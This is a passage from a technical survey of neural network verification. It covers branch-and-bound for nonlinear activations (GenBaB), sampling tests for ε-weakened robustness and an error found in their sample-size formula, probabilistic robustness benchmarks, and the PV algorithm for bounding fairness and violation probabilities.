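Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, present a general method, GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. It handles sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU (a smoothed version of ReLU), as well as operations with two inputs such as multiplication. It has to make two choices at each step:

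- **Where to split.** Before verification starts, GenBaB works out the best split point for each possible range of a function, meaning the one that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. It stores the answers in a table. This takes one to two minutes for an activation function and about 12 minutes for models that contain multiplication.
- **Which neuron to split.** GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the final bound. A full recalculation for every candidate would take too long, so it reuses linear bounds that it saved on the first pass.

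As with ReLU, the verifier can adjust the bounding lines. For a curve such as the sigmoid, it can move the point where the tangent touches. For a GELU whose range includes zero, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is a tangent that the verifier can move. A product xy has two natural lower planes and two natural upper planes, and the verifier can use any mixture of each pair. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the lower planes are 0 and x + y − 1, and the upper planes are x and y. At x = y = 0.5, these planes allow any value from 0 to 0.5, while the true product is 0.25.

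The running example shows what splitting can save. With a fixed grid, proving δ = 0.1 took 24 segments. With splits at scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, one line above the first sigmoid and one below the second are enough in each part:

| Scores | Logits for s = 0 | Logits for s = 1 | Largest gap the lines allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | −1 to −0.6 | −1 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.6 to 0.2 | −1 to −0.2 | 0.0999 |
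| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0999 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 0.097 |

The splits at 0.1 and 0.5 are where ReLU neurons change state, so the sigmoid itself needed only one split. In the second row, the lower tangent is adjusted to touch the curve at a logit of −0.3. A tangent at the midpoint would give 0.104, and the verifier would have to split again.

A MILP solver also branches, to choose a segment for each neuron, but the grid of segments fixes its precision in advance. If the true gap differs from δ by less than the grid's error, as with 12 segments above, more computing time will not produce a proof. Branching on the curve itself adds precision only where the query requires it, and can continue for as long as time allows.

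### How much branching helps

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on robustness, not fairness. They used small image classifiers with r = 1/255, and kept only images that simple bounds could not settle and for which an attack had found no counterexample. Each query had 300 seconds. The figures are the number of images verified out of 100, for networks with four layers of 100 neurons:

| Activation | No branching | Basic branching | GenBaB |
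|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 82 |

Most of the gain over basic branching came from choosing better neurons to branch on. On the sine network, this alone raised the number of verified images from 9 to 56, and the table of split points added four more. The advantage was smaller on wider networks. With sigmoid and 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB verified 24 images, compared with 16 without branching.

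The vision transformers also contain ReLU neurons, and branching on those alone raised the count on the smallest transformer from 1 to 47 out of a possible 67. Splitting the softmax and the other curved operations as well raised it to 49. On each of the four transformers, this extra splitting added only one or two images.

Shi and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on the three attention networks from Wei and colleagues, with the same 500 images and the same radius of 0.02, so the methods can be compared directly:

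| Images verified | Small network | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines at each step | 339 | 150 | 65 |
| Tangent to the log-sum-exp bound | 406 | 358 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN without branching | 444 | 388 | 176 |
| α,β-CROWN with GenBaB | 450 | 455 | 232 |
| Most that could be robust | 463 | 479 | 482 |

There is little left to gain on the small and medium networks, but on the large one the best method leaves more than half of the candidates unsettled. These networks have only a single attention layer. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes transformer verification as at a very early stage.

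Curved functions also make verifier errors more likely. In an earlier study, a version of Marabou reportedly verified 96 of 100 images on a network with nine sigmoid layers. Shi and colleagues point out that an attack finds counterexamples for eight of the 100 images, so at least four of the 96 proofs must be wrong.

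## Testing ε-weakened robustness by random sampling

ε-weakened robustness concerns the share of inputs in a set that get the right class, whereas verifiers prove statements about every input in the set. The easiest way to estimate this share is to draw inputs at random and count how many the network classifies correctly. Each draw requires running the network once, so the method works with any activation function and on very large networks. But the verdict may be wrong, and the user has to know how likely that is.

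Huang and colleagues built two tools that work this way. EWRD decides whether a network is ε-weakened robust at a given radius, and EWRE searches for the largest radius at which it is. For the applicant in the running example with x = 0.40 and s = 0, the share of inputs that fail at any r between 0.15 and 0.40 is (r − 0.15)/(2r). This share is 12.5% at r = 0.20, so the network is not ε-weakened robust there for ε = 0.1. It is 10% at r = 0.1875, so allowing 10% of inputs to fail increases the radius by a quarter from the ordinary robustness radius of 0.15.

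Huang and colleagues also hoped to make results depend less on an input's position. An input near the edge of a large safe region has a tiny robustness radius, so the radius is a poor description of the region. Weakening the property barely helps in the running example, where allowing 10% failures raises the robustness radius of an applicant with x = 0.26 only from 0.01 to 0.0125. For images with thousands of pixels, the increase can be far larger.

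### Why an exact answer is hard

Deciding ε-weakened robustness exactly is PP-complete. PP is the class of yes/no questions that a fast randomised program can answer correctly more than half the time, however slightly. Huang and colleagues prove that the problem belongs to PP by describing such a program for a finite set of inputs. The program draws one input from the ball and tosses a coin. On heads, it answers yes if the network classifies the input correctly. On tails, it ignores the input and answers yes with a probability just below ε. If the correct share is exactly 1 − ε, the probability of a yes is (1 − ε)/2 plus slightly less than ε/2, which is just under one half. A larger correct share raises the probability above one half.

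The other part of the proof shows that every problem in PP can be turned into this one. It starts from majority satisfiability, a PP-complete problem that asks whether at least half of all true/false assignments satisfy a formula. Huang and colleagues convert the formula into a network, using the same kind of clause neuron as Sälzer and Lange. One output counts the clauses that hold, and the other is always m − 0.5 for a formula with m clauses, so the network outputs the first class only when every clause holds. If inputs can only be 0 or 1, the ball of radius 1 around the all-zero input contains every assignment, and the share of the ball in the first class equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. For the formula "p or q", this share is three out of four, so the network is ε-weakened robust at ε = 1/2. Because the definition requires strictly more than half, Huang and colleagues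 first add a variable to the formula so that a share of exactly half becomes more than half.

Computing the failing share exactly is #P-hard, and Huang and colleagues present the yes/no question as an easier substitute. It is not much easier, since exact answers for a series of values of ε would determine the share by binary search. Sampling is practical because it doesn't try to distinguish shares extremely close to ε from ε itself. A formula with 100 variables may have 2^99 satisfying assignments or one fewer, and no feasible sample could tell these cases apart. A user who only needs to distinguish a failing share of 1% from one of 0.5% doesn't need that precision.

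### The hypothesis test

EWRD draws N inputs uniformly from the ball and accepts the network if the proportion it classifies correctly is at least a threshold c. When the ball is a box, drawing uniformly means choosing each coordinate independently. For a Euclidean ball, the tool picks a random direction, using Gaussian random numbers, and then a distance. Drawing from the surrounding box and keeping only the points inside the ball would be impractical, because in high dimensions almost all of the box lies outside the ball.

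The test can wrongly accept a network whose failing share is ε or more, or wrongly reject one whose share is below ε. The user sets a limit on the chance of each error, and both limits are 0.001 in the experiments. A finite sample cannot keep both chances small for networks just above and just below ε, so the limit on wrong rejections applies only to networks whose failing share is at or below a lower threshold. Huang and colleagues set this threshold 0.005 below ε, or closer to ε when ε is smaller than about 0.005. With ε = 0.01, the test should nearly always reject a network with a failing share of 1% and nearly always accept one with a share of 0.5%. Between the two, it may reject networks that satisfy the property.

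The program stops as soon as the remaining draws cannot change the verdict. This saves a lot of time on networks that fail often but almost none on networks that pass. If the test draws 891 inputs and tolerates seven failures, the program needs at least 884 draws to accept a network. In the running example at r = 0.20, where an eighth of the inputs fail, it reaches the eighth failure and rejects after 64 draws on average.

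### A missing square root

The preprint's formula for N contains an error that makes the test much less reliable than it promises. The formula relies on the normal approximation. If the network is right on a share p of the ball, the proportion of correct answers in N draws has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

The preprint uses the variance of a single draw, p(1 − p), instead of its square root. At p = 0.99 this gives 0.0099 rather than 0.0995, so the formula understates the random variation tenfold.

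For ε = 0.01 and error limits of 0.001, the main formula gives 85 draws. A separate condition, meant to ensure that the normal approximation is good enough, raises this to 891, and the threshold then allows seven failures. A network that fails on exactly 1% of inputs produces 8.9 failures in 891 draws on average. The probability that it produces seven or fewer, and so passes, is 33% instead of the intended 0.1%. The test also rejects a network that fails on 0.5% of inputs about 8% of the time. Drawing more inputs would not fix the wrong acceptances, because the threshold is calculated with the same mistake and moves closer to 1 − ε as N grows.

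With the square root restored, the formula gives 11,044 draws and a limit of 78 failures. The same correction for the other values of ε in the experiments gives:

| ε | Draws as printed | Chance of accepting a failing share of exactly ε | Failing share an acceptance rules out with 0.1% error | Draws after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8,991 | 46% | 0.24% | about 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 891 | 33% | 2.2% | about 11,000 |
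| 0.1 | 11,829 | 18% | 10.6% | about 134,000 |
| 0.2 | 38,379 | 11% | 20.4% | about 242,000 |

The experiments appear to have used the flawed formula, judging by the published run times. On ResNet18, a standard image classifier, a query at ε = 0.2 took 43 times as long as one at ε = 0.01. The printed sample sizes also differ by a factor of 43, whereas the corrected ones differ by a factor of 22.

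The results are still usable if readers adjust the bound on the failing share. An acceptance at ε = 0.01 is good evidence that the share is below 2.2%, and at ε = 0.1 or 0.2 the adjustment is small. The method also remains practical after correction, since the ResNet18 query at ε = 0.01 would take about four seconds instead of 0.3. Huang and colleagues published a later version in 2022 at ISSTA, a software testing conference, and again promise "user-controllable error bounds" in the abstract. The sample-size line in the code is worth checking before relying on those bounds.

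### Tests without the approximation

The normal approximation is unnecessary because the number of failures in independent draws follows a binomial distribution exactly. If a share ε of inputs fails, the probability of seeing no failure in N draws is (1 − ε)^N. Since 0.99^688 is just under 0.001, 688 draws with no failure are enough to reject a failing share of 1% or more at an error rate of 0.001. Rejecting a share of 0.1% or more at the same error rate takes 6,905 draws with no failure.

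A test that permits no failures often rejects networks that are good but imperfect. A network with a failing share of 0.5% would pass only 3% of the time. The user can allow for this by deciding before the first draw how many failures to permit. With seven permitted failures, the test needs a little under 2,000 draws to keep the probability of a wrong acceptance below 0.001. An exact test needs about 11,000 draws to distinguish a failing share of 1% from one of 0.5% with both error rates at 0.001, and the corrected formula gives about the same number.

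Other general formulas err on the side of caution. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any failing share. To estimate a share within t, with an error rate of a, it requires more than

ln(2/a) / (2t²)

draws. For t = 0.005 and a = 0.001 that is about 152,000. The formula is valid but wasteful for rare failures, because it allows for as much random variation as a share of one half would produce.

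In an example from *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020), telling a share of 10% from one of 10.1% at an error rate of 1% takes over 55 million draws with a similar inequality. Baluta and colleagues estimate that this would take a graphics processor 1,083 hours on a network with 152 layers. Many of those draws are due to the inequality, since the normal approximation, used correctly, needs about 2 million. Their tool, PROVERO, runs a series of tests with varying parameters and needs far fewer draws in practice. They report that it handles large networks within an hour and still keeps to the stated error rate.

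A sample can also bound a number, such as a logit. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal inference, which sorts the sampled values and takes one near the extreme as a bound for unseen inputs. If the bound is the most extreme of m values, it holds for at least a share 1 − ε of the ball with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.01, 99.9% confidence again takes 688 draws. In the running example, the lowest logit among 688 random scores would be a lower bound on the logit for at least 99% of the scores in range, with 99.9% confidence.

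Hashemi and colleagues apply the method to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. They bound all the logits together, because testing each pixel separately would let the chances of error add up over many thousands of pixels and weaken the overall guarantee. They enclose a cloud of sampled outputs in a convex shape, then use further samples to measure how far outputs can fall outside it. They then mark each pixel as robust, non-robust or unknown. The guarantee covers only a share of the perturbations, so "robust" has a weaker meaning here than in a verifier's proof.

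### Searching for the largest radius

EWRE finds the largest radius by binary search, which tests the middle of an interval and keeps the half that must contain the answer. For the applicant at x = 0.40 with ε = 0.1 and an upper limit of 0.40, the search goes as follows:

| Radius tested | Failing share | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12.5% | fails |
| 0.10 | 0% | passes |
| 0.15 | 0% | passes |
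| 0.175 | 7.1% | passes |
| 0.1875 | 10% | fails, exactly at the limit |

As the search closes in on the answer, the failing share approaches ε, where the sampling test is least able to decide. Later queries therefore add less precision than the narrowing interval suggests. The errors also accumulate. The run times imply about a dozen queries per search, so even a correct test with an error rate of 0.1% per query could accept a wrong radius up to 1.2% of the time. (The printed algorithm halves the difference between the two ends of the interval instead of their sum. Taken literally, it would never finish on this example, so this must be a misprint.)

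Binary search also assumes that the failing share grows with the radius. Huang and colleagues say this is usually true but do not prove it, and there are exceptions. If the test draws only valid scores, between 0 and 1, the failing share for this applicant rises to 31% at r = 0.40 and then falls to 25% at r = 0.60, because the ball has reached 0 and can only expand upwards, where every score gets a yes. At ε = 0.28, the network passes at every radius up to 0.34, fails from 0.34 to 0.49, and passes again at larger radii. A binary search from 0 to 0.60 would return 0.34, even though the network also passes at 0.60.

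The assumption fails completely around a misclassified input, because the failing share starts at 100% and can only decrease. For such inputs, Huang and colleagues fix the radius in advance and run a single test.

### What the experiments found

The experiments date from 2020 and mostly use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. They measure the radius in brightness levels out of 255. On a network with 7,154 neurons, the verifier ERAN could usually prove perfect robustness only for radii below 2. EWRD found 70% of the regions 0.001-weakened robust at a radius of 18.49. On four larger networks, the average radii around correctly classified images were:

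| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| RegNetX | 52.9 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 64.3 | 61.8 |
| DPN92 | 34.4 | 49.2 | 54.9 | 59.8 |

On ResNet18 the radius grows by less than a quarter when the permitted share of failures rises from 1% to 20%, so failures go from rare to common over a small increase in radius. On DenseNet121 the average radius falls from 64.3 at ε = 0.15 to 61.8 at ε = 0.2. This should not happen on a single set of images, because a region that passes at ε = 0.15 also passes at ε = 0.2. Either the images differed between columns or the search made errors.

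Huang and colleagues also tested whether the radius can distinguish networks with similar accuracy. They trained five similar classifiers of handwritten digits, with accuracies between 98.4% and 99.0%, and measured radii at ε = 0.02 on 1,000 images. On average, the radii were smaller than the baseline network's for a network trained too long, one without its pooling layer and, especially, one without input normalisation. They trained the fifth network after removing 90% of the examples of the digit 5, and its radii were clearly smallest around images of 5.

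The result for the digit 5 is the most convincing, because it can be compared with the nine other digits on the same network. The other differences could partly be chance, since the preprint describes only one network of each kind. Le and Cao found that the random seed alone can greatly change a digit classifier's certified robustness. They tested ordinary robustness, but their finding is a good reason to repeat this experiment with several seeds.

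Some misclassified images were surrounded mostly by images that the network classified correctly. On RegNetX, 4.18% of misclassified images were 0.01-weakened robust at a radius of 52.86, so random noise nearly always corrected the mistake. Huang and colleagues also tested sets of acceptable labels on a photo of a car. When they accepted "truck" as well as "car", the probability of any other answer stayed below 0.001 up to a radius of 42.21, much larger than for "car" alone. They still counted "plane" as an error because a self-driving system might not brake for a plane.

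### Why ERAN's run times are not comparable

Huang and colleagues compared EWRD's run times with ERAN's, on the grounds that the two problems are close when ε is very small:

| Network | EWRD, ε = 0.001 | EWRD, ε = 0.0001 | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 48,064 neurons | 0.55 s | 2.7 s | 3.0 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6,144 neurons | 0.51 s | 5.9 s | 530 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 3.3 s | 40 s | 2,971 s |

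The missing square root hardly affects these figures, because at such small values of ε the separate condition on N already requires thousands of draws. ERAN tries to prove that no input in the ball fails, while EWRD gathers evidence that few do. About 10^2147 possible images lie within two brightness levels of a CIFAR-10 image. If a share of 0.0001 of them fails, there are still about 10^2143 counterexamples, and any one of them disproves the property that ERAN checks. Successful draws cannot prove that property unless they cover every input.

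For text, a tool can sometimes try every change an attacker could make and list the results as a proof that anyone can check. Yang and colleagues point out that if the attacker may replace only a fixed number of words, the number of possible texts grows polynomially with the length. In a 200-word review with five substitutes per word, there are about half a million ways to change two words, but about 40 billion ways to change four.

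### Noise in high dimensions

Much of the gap between a safe radius below 2 and a weakened radius in the tens comes from geometry. Suppose a linear classifier adds up the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each with a weight of 1 or −1. An attacker who changes every number by r in the worst direction moves the sum by 3,072r. If the changes are instead random and uniform between −r and r, they mostly cancel, and the change in the sum has a standard deviation of only 32r. The failing share reaches 1% when the classifier's margin is 2.33 standard deviations, or about 74r. The 0.01-weakened radius of this classifier is therefore about 41 times its safe radius. At that ratio, a weakened radius of 59 could go with a safe radius of 1.4.

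In this example both radii are proportional to the classifier's margin, so they rank images in the same order. This may help explain why Baluta and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the largest perturbation at which the failing share stays negligible correlates strongly with the distances at which well-known attacks succeed. They propose this perturbation size as a measure of robustness that does not depend on the choice of attack. But the ratio of 41 depends on the weights. A classifier that relies on a few pixels has a smaller ratio, so the measure could misjudge which of two networks is easier to attack.

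Uniform sampling also tests almost only the outer edge of the ball. In 3,072 dimensions, the ball of radius 0.99r has 0.99^3072 of the volume of the ball of radius r, or about 4 in 10^14. Practically every draw changes at least one number by nearly the full r, so a network could fail on every input within 0.99r and still pass the test at r. For the misclassified images, the result therefore shows that the network was right on very noisy versions of them, but not necessarily on images close to them.

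Real disturbances rarely look like uniform noise. A raindrop changes a patch of neighbouring pixels together, so the random cancellation that makes the weakened radius so large would not occur. The definition allows measures other than volume, so a user who can simulate raindrops could sample those instead and apply the same binomial test.

### Rare failures

Even a small failing share can be far too large in practice. If a camera takes 30 frames a second with independent noise in each, a share of 0.001 would produce an error about every 33 seconds. A test with an error rate of 0.001 needs 6.9 billion draws without a failure to rule out a share of one in a billion. That would take about 27 days for one image at the speed EWRD reached on ResNet18.

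Multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues introduced to this field in 2019, estimates such shares with far fewer draws by breaking a rare event into a chain of common ones. In the running example at r = 0.1501, about one score in 3,000 fails. A direct estimate based on 100 failures would need 300,000 draws. A splitting method might instead proceed like this:

1. Draw 1,000 scores from the ball and keep the half with the lowest logits.
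2. Make new scores by nudging the survivors at random, and reject any nudge that lifts the logit back above the cut-off.
3. Keep the lower half again, and repeat until most of the scores fail.

After 11 halvings, about 68% of the remaining scores are failures. The estimated share of failures is then 0.68/2^11, or about one in 3,000, using about 12,000 draws. Estimating a share of one in a trillion would take about 40 halvings.

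The method depends on logits changing gradually towards the failures. If a small pocket of failing inputs is surrounded by inputs with high logits, the early rounds discard everything near it and the estimate comes out too low. Huang and colleagues object that the method gives no formal guarantee about its estimates. They argue that an estimate cannot settle whether a network meets a safety limit if the chance of a wrong decision is unknown. Methods that bound the share of failing inputs by splitting up the input space, such as ε-ProVe, avoid that objection.

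### Random noise and attackers

Researchers now usually call the share of inputs classified correctly "probabilistic robustness", in contrast to adversarial robustness, which fails if there is a single counterexample. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but conservative, and presents probabilistic robustness as a middle way between them.

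A network can withstand most random changes to its input and still be easy to attack. Yang and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model, on film reviews and succeeded in over 89.7% of cases by replacing 4.5 words on average. Yet for more than 90% of the reviews, random substitutions left the answer correct with a probability above 0.9. An attacker who guesses at random needs about 1/ε attempts, and one who follows the network's gradients needs far fewer.

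*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. Some of its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are below, with the radius given as a share of the full brightness range. The noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Correct under AutoAttack | Correct under noise, r = 0.03 | Correct under noise, r = 0.12 |
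|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | near 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| On Gaussian noise | 93.3% | near 0% | 99.4% | 85.3% |
| On attacks (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

For the standard network, 89.8% of the correctly classified images were 0.01-weakened robust at r = 0.03, although AutoAttack caused it to misclassify every image. Adversarial training improved both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, while training on noise improved only one of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest there may be little practical need for methods that target it separately.

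That conclusion depends on leaving out the images each network gets wrong without noise. Multiplying the noise columns by the accuracy gives a rough share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise:

| Training | r = 0.03 | r = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93% | 45% |
| On uniform noise | 93% | 66% |
| On Gaussian noise | 93% | 80% |
| On attacks (PGD) | 84% | 80% |
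| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86% | 82% |

By this count, adversarial training lowers the number of correct answers under mild noise and matches Gaussian training only under strong noise. Gaussian training would be better for a user who worries about noise but not attackers. It should also be faster, since training on uniform noise took 3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for adversarial training and 160 for the hybrid.

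These figures are also hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' radii. Their ResNet18's failure rate stayed within about 1% up to an average radius of 59 brightness levels, while the standard network in PRBench failed on more than half of the noisy images at 31. Different training may account for some of the gap, but it is too wide for the missing square root to explain.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, connect the two kinds of robustness in theory. They prove a lower limit on the correct share and train the network to raise it. The limit contains several terms from information theory, but these cancel to give a simple rule known as Markov's inequality:

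failing share ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss on any failing input)

The loss is −ln of the probability the network gives to the right class. On a failing input that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. For the applicant at x = 0.40 with r = 0.20, the average loss is 0.467, so the rule limits the failing share to 67%. The true share is 12.5%, so the bound is valid but too loose to certify anything. By the same cancellation, raising the limit exactly would be ordinary training on noisy inputs. The adversarial element comes from how the method samples. It draws high-loss inputs more often, then gives the most extreme ones less weight.

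In randomised smoothing, a defence against attacks, the share of correct answers around an input matters more than the distance to the nearest counterexample. A smoothed classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Baluta and colleagues describe two networks, and the one whose nearest counterexample is further away misclassifies most of the surrounding ball. Its smoothed version therefore gets the input wrong, while the other network's smoothed version gets it right. In the running example, a vote at r = 0.20 would give the applicant at x = 0.40 a yes, because 87.5% of the noisy scores get a yes. The 2022 version of Huang and colleagues' work adds a defence that seems to rest on a similar principle, summed up in the abstract as "to resist perturbation with perturbation".

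## Proving bounds on probabilities: group fairness and the share of failing inputs

A random sample can show that a network very probably fails on less than 1% of inputs. A verifier can sometimes prove it by adding up the probabilities of the input regions where it has proved whether the network fails, as FairQuant does for the share of inputs treated fairly. This gives lower and upper bounds on the true probability, which are certain if the inputs follow the distribution that the user assumed.

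### One form for both properties

Boetius and colleagues use one form that covers both demographic parity and ε-weakened robustness. It starts from one or more probabilities

p = Pr[g(x, net(x)) ≥ 0]

where x is a random input and g is a function that is at least zero exactly when the event of interest happens. A second function f combines these probabilities, and the property holds if f is at least zero.

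ε-weakened robustness needs only one probability. The input is uniform over the ball, g is the margin of the correct class, and f(p) = p − (1 − ε). (The definition requires strictly more than zero, which matters only if p is exactly 1 − ε.)

Parity needs four. In the running example, where s = 1 is the disadvantaged group, they are:

p1 = Pr[yes and s = 1], p2 = Pr[s = 1]

p3 = Pr[yes and s = 0], p4 = Pr[s = 0]

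f = (p1 · p4)/(p2 · p3) − γ

For the combined event "yes and s = 1", g is min(z, s − 1), which is at least zero only if both conditions hold. More conditions can be added to the same minimum. For example, a user could check parity only among qualified applicants by adding a term that is negative for anyone under 18.

### Why the exact probability is hard to compute

If the inputs come from a finite set and are equally likely, the probability of a violation can be computed by counting the inputs that cause one. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this counting task, known as #DNN-Verification. The verifier receives a network, a condition on the input and a condition on the output, and returns the number of inputs that meet the first condition and produce outputs that meet the second.

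*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems of counting solutions when a computer can check each solution quickly. The proof reuses Katz and colleagues' conversion of 3-SAT formulas into networks. The assignments that satisfy a formula correspond one to one with the network's violating inputs, so a program that counted violating inputs quickly could also count satisfying assignments quickly. Counting those assignments is at least as hard as telling whether there are any.

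Probabilistic verification includes this counting task as a special case, so it is #P-hard. Boetius and colleagues note that this hardness result does not settle which problems can be solved in practice. To check parity at γ = 0.8, a verifier only has to determine whether the ratio is above or below 0.8.

### How PV closes in on a probability

Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, PV, searches for each of the probabilities in parallel:

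1. Start with one box that contains every possible input. The probability p lies between 0 and 1.
2. Choose the undecided boxes with the largest probability, as many as the processor can handle at once.
3. Use bound propagation to find a lower and an upper limit on g in each box. If the lower limit is at least zero, the event happens everywhere in the box. If the upper limit is below zero, it happens nowhere in the box.
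4. Add the probability of the "everywhere" boxes to the lower limit on p, and subtract the probability of the "nowhere" boxes from the upper limit.
5. Put the limits on all the probabilities into f, using interval arithmetic. If f is at least zero throughout its range, the property holds. If f is below zero throughout, the property fails.
6. Otherwise, cut the boxes that are still undecided in two and return to step 2.

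For parity, the lowest possible ratio is the disadvantaged group's lowest possible approval rate divided by the advantaged group's highest. Suppose PV has bounded the disadvantaged group's rate by [0.60, 0.70] and the advantaged group's by [0.70, 0.80]. The ratio then lies between 0.75 and 1, so parity at γ = 0.8 is undecided. Once PV tightens the bounds to [0.64, 0.66] and [0.74, 0.76], the ratio is at least 0.84, which proves parity.

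The table follows an actual search on the running example, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each row cuts the undecided box in each group once more:

| Cuts per group | Approval rate, s = 1 | Approval rate, s = 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–2 |
| 2 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 | 0.5–1 |
| 3 | 0.625–0.75 | 0.75–0.875 | 0.714–1 |
| 4 | 0.625–0.688 | 0.75–0.813 | 0.769–0.917 |
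| 5 | 0.625–0.656 | 0.75–0.781 | 0.800–0.875 |
| 6 | 0.641–0.656 | 0.75–0.766 | 0.837–0.875 |

Five cuts are just enough to prove parity at γ = 0.8, because 0.625/0.78125 is exactly 0.8. They also disprove parity at γ = 0.9. The true ratio is 0.867.

The same search can check ε-weakened robustness for the applicant with x = 0.40 and s = 0 at r = 0.20. After three cuts, it proves that at least 87.5% of the scores in the ball get a yes, so the network passes at ε = 0.15. After six cuts, the upper limit on that share is down to 89.1%, so the network fails at ε = 0.10.

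With several attributes, PV also has to choose which one to cut. It makes a quick interval estimate of how much each possible cut would tighten the bounds, then chooses the cut that should tighten them most.

### Soundness and completeness

PV's limits are valid at every step, so a user can stop the search at any time and keep the current ones. Bound propagation never places a box in the wrong category, and the boxes do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added. The total for the "everywhere" boxes is therefore at most the probability of the event, and the total for the "nowhere" boxes is at most the probability that the event does not occur. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Boetius and colleagues do not deal with rounding. A verdict that rests on a ratio of exactly 0.8, like the one after five cuts, would need to be checked for rounding errors.

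PV is complete under four conditions:

- **The property is not exactly on its threshold.** The example's true ratio is 13/15. If γ were also 13/15, the limits would close in on it from both sides forever.
- **The function g is exactly zero with probability zero.** ReLU networks can be constant over whole regions. If that constant is zero, the lower limit on g can creep towards zero without reaching it.
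- **The bounds on g become exact as the boxes shrink.** Boetius and colleagues prove this for interval arithmetic and for CROWN, the linear bound propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds.
- **The search neglects nothing.** It must eventually cut every attribute and return to every undecided box that has a positive probability.

A user can get around the first two conditions by tightening the thresholds very slightly. The last condition fails for the cutting rule that Boetius and colleagues used in their experiments, because the rule might ignore an attribute forever. A variant that regularly cuts the longest side of the box satisfies the condition and performed about as well.

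### Distributions and categories

PV needs a formula for the probability that an input falls in any given box. Such formulas exist for most standard distributions of a single attribute, for mixtures of them, and for Bayesian networks, which describe how each attribute depends on others, such as income on age and education. For attributes that follow a correlated normal distribution, the user can put a linear layer in front of the network to turn independent normal inputs into correlated ones. PV then works with the independent inputs.

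PV can handle unbounded attributes. It splits such an attribute at zero and then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the outermost box has too little probability to matter.

For whole-number attributes such as age, PV only needs to round after each cut. For a one-hot category such as occupation, it separates one value from the rest, such as teachers from everyone else. An undecided box may still include impossible mixtures of occupations. These mixtures can loosen the bounds on g, but they have zero probability, so they do not distort the final figure.

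### How PV performed

Boetius and colleagues first compared PV with FairSquare, the verifier from *Quantifying Program Bias*. FairSquare also adds up boxes, but it finds them with an SMT solver, which takes much longer than bound propagation. The benchmark combines three networks that predict high salaries, three population models and two versions of parity, with γ = 0.85. PV solved all 18 problems, while FairSquare solved 14 within its 15-minute limit. On those 14, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 for FairSquare. These networks have only one or two hidden neurons, so the result is weak evidence of how the verifiers compare on larger ones.

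The ACAS Xu aircraft networks are a harder test, with 300 hidden neurons and five inputs. The property requires that a network not rank "clear of conflict" as the worst of its five possible instructions when the other aircraft is distant and very slow. Many of the networks violate this property, so the table gives the violation rate under uniformly distributed inputs, next to the results of two specialised tools. ProVe_SLR divides the inputs until it can compute the exact rate. ε-ProVe checks boxes of inputs by sampling, and its upper limit on the rate holds with 99.9% confidence.

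| Method | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV, 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| PV, 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| PV, 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| ProVe_SLR | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min |
| ε-ProVe | at most 3.61% in 65 s | at most 0.73% in 20 s | at most 4.52% in 57 s |

PV took an hour on a ten-year-old desktop processor, while ProVe_SLR took four to twelve hours on a newer machine with a graphics card. PV therefore compares well if a margin of 0.7 percentage points is acceptable.

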